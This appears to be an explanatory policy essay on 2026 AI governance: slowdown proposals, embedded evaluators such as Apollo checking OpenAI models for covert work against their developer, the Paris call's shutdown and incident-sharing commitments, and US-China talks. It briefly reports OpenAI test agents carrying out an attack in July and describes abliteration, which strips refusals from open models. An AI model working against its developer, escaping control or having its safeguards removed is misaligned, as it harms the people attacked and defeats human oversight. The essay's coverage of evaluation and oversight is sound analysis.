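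### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In 2026, people inside the AI industry renewed the demand for a slowdown. Employees of AI companies made their case in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. No head of a leading laboratory had signed the 2023 letter.

Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman, who had complained in 2023 that the pause letter lacked technical nuance, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

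The earlier letter had asked for an immediate six-month halt, by government order if necessary, and for protocols to be written in that time. Amodei proposed three steps that began with scrutiny and left the slowdown to later coordination, with no fixed halt. This sequence is easier for a company to accept, but it postpones the hardest decision, because the companies would still have to agree on how fast is too fast.

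A good argument for starting with evaluators is that a company has more reason to be careful when it can check that its rival is careful too, as the payoff example based on Askell and colleagues' work suggests. The second step would still carry an antitrust risk, so it might need a government's approval.

The American government has shown little interest in international agreement on AI. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI altogether. In May, digital ministers from the G7 countries acknowledged only "certain risks", including misuse by malicious actors, according to CP24 (2026). France had hoped for more on a separate subject, AI's energy use, but considered it progress that the Americans had agreed to discuss it. Trump had refused to put a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

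The worry about China is the most serious of these objections, because Chinese developers gain time if only American ones slow down. Amodei's third step is meant to address this, but for rivals to cooperate, each must be able to check what the other is training, and Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring chips was largely a list of unsolved technical problems. Vance's argument about risk-taking is weaker when the rules apply only to a handful of the richest companies, because most businesses that use AI could still take risks, though they might have to wait longer for a better model.

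### Evaluators inside the companies

The first of Amodei's steps has gone furthest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on 21 September, explains what it could involve. Most outside testers have used the same kind of interface as customers, shortly before a model's release. An embedded evaluator would have access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, documents and staff.

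This would let an evaluator examine risks that no test of the finished model can reveal. For example, a company might run thousands of agents on its own research, with permission to change code. The safety of this depends partly on what the agents are allowed to do and whether anyone is watching them, and a tester who sees only the model cannot judge either. GovAI recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions placed on them, and the model's alignment. Its researchers want continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising the alarm.

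On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. This is far more access than ARC received for GPT-4.

Apollo, which tests models for deception, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for evidence on four claims:

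- training did not reward a model for working secretly against its developer
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not tried it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

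These terms are reasonable for a first attempt, but they are not what Altman had promised. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the September pledge was for employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. Four months is also well short of continuous assessment. The assessors can publish a warning, which ARC could not, but OpenAI still decides whether to act on it.

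### Who signed the Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them joining by video. It continued talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The result was a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). (The Élysée is the French president's office.)

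Official lists of the signatories differ. The longer list of countries is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

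The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the day before, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It also lists a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. According to the Canadian page, the list was still being updated, which probably explains why the Dutch version has three more countries, but not why it lacks Sakana AI. Many press reports used the shorter list of six states.

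The absences matter more than the discrepancies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Musk's xAI is on neither official list. The EU, which has the strictest binding rules on these models, had no official representative at the meeting, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Of the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris.

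### What the signatories promised

Under the first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers are to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They are to pay particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories want to use the network of safety institutes to make results from different countries comparable.

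They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. At present, one company's system card may report that it allowed ten attempts at a task while another's reports 100 or doesn't give the number. A common format could require companies to state it. Companies would still decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, and results that show a model to be dangerous are the most likely to be sensitive.

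The wording on independent testing gets weaker as it becomes more specific. All the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and competent third-party evaluation. That would be a serious obligation in a country with such standards, but the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no compulsory federal standard for building frontier models.

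The developers themselves made a weaker promise, to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in ways consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company could argue that what it already does is enough. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, signed a week later, go further than this clause requires.

The newest element is a promise by developers to build in ways to restrict, pause or shut down a model's operation, including during training and internal use. The mention of internal use covers a real gap, because OpenAI's agents in the July attack were in a test and had not reached customers. The Paris text requires developers to be able to stop a model, but it sets no limit beyond which they must do so.

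The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public. The signatories acknowledge the danger of open weights in a passage on "abliteration", a technique for altering an open model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They agree that addressing the risk is important and that open models have benefits worth preserving, but they don't say what a developer should do before publishing weights.

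The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in quickly sharing news of serious cyber incidents, failures of control and earlier signs of danger. They will also explore whether a new mechanism would help. Governments promise confidential channels and protection from retaliation for employees and others who report serious risks.

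A working alert system might have helped identify the source of the July attack sooner. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. With such a system, Hugging Face, which has now signed the same text as OpenAI, could have sent technical traces of the attack to every major developer at once and asked them to search their records. But the Paris call, unlike New York's law and the European code, sets no deadline for a warning.

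The signatories accept that laws need to make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they do not propose who that should be.

### The lack of sanctions

Nobody faces a penalty for breaking these promises. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or system of sanctions, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc noted the lack of shared limits on risk and reported a complaint from the French AI safety group CeSIA that the call has no means of enforcement.

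Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, made the same criticism more bluntly. He told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". As evidence that voluntary standards fail, he cited the families in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police.

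That case involved a dangerous user rather than a model that had escaped control, so it is only indirect evidence about the Paris call. It does illustrate the general problem that, when reporting is voluntary, a company has to decide under its own rules and at its own cost whether a warning sign is serious enough to report.

A defender of the call could reply that governments often agree on a method before they make it compulsory. If the signatories produce a common format for risk assessments, a legislature could later require companies to use it. The text's lack of dates weakens this reply, because companies have no deadline for contributing to the repository.

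### The Paris call and the five questions

The table compares the Paris call with the commitments that companies made in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

| Question | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Paris call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers building? | Yes, including risk assessment before and during training | Yes, including shutdown during training and internal use |
| Fixes a stopping point? | Yes, at thresholds each company sets | No; developers must be able to stop a model |
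| Provides an outside check? | Companies explain how outsiders take part, if they do | Independent evaluation in principle, where appropriate |
| Binds anyone? | No | No |
| Applies across companies and countries? | 16 companies at first and 20 later, including a Chinese one | Nine companies and nine states on the Dutch list, without the United States or China |

The French presidency called the text the first to bring together companies' commitments for a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. That claim is hard to reconcile with Seoul, where more developers, including Google and Meta, had signed commitments. The text is new in that heads of government and company heads both signed it, so each group can now remind the other of what it promised.

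The Paris document is weaker than the Seoul commitments on when to stop. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Paris signatories did not repeat this promise, but they cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork and say they are building on existing frameworks, so it presumably still stands for the companies that made it. Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause in the same year.

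Even the signatories may not want identical rules. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer technical cooperation after the meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A common test with different national limits would improve on the present situation, because outsiders could at least see which country was more lenient.

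### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers, are holding separate talks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

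The channel could be valuable in an emergency. If an AI agent attacked an American power company from a server in China, officials in Washington would need to know quickly whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack or a developer had lost control of a test. A wrong guess could be more dangerous than the attack. But the governments would use the channel only after something had gone wrong. It does not let either government inspect the other's training runs, and it does not require companies in either country to test a model or stop building one.

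The next two large opportunities for a wider agreement come in 2027, when the United States will hold the presidency of the G7 and Britain will hold that of the G20, which includes China. According to Libnanews, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, intends to make AI a leading topic of the G20's discussions and to offer the expertise of Britain's institute.
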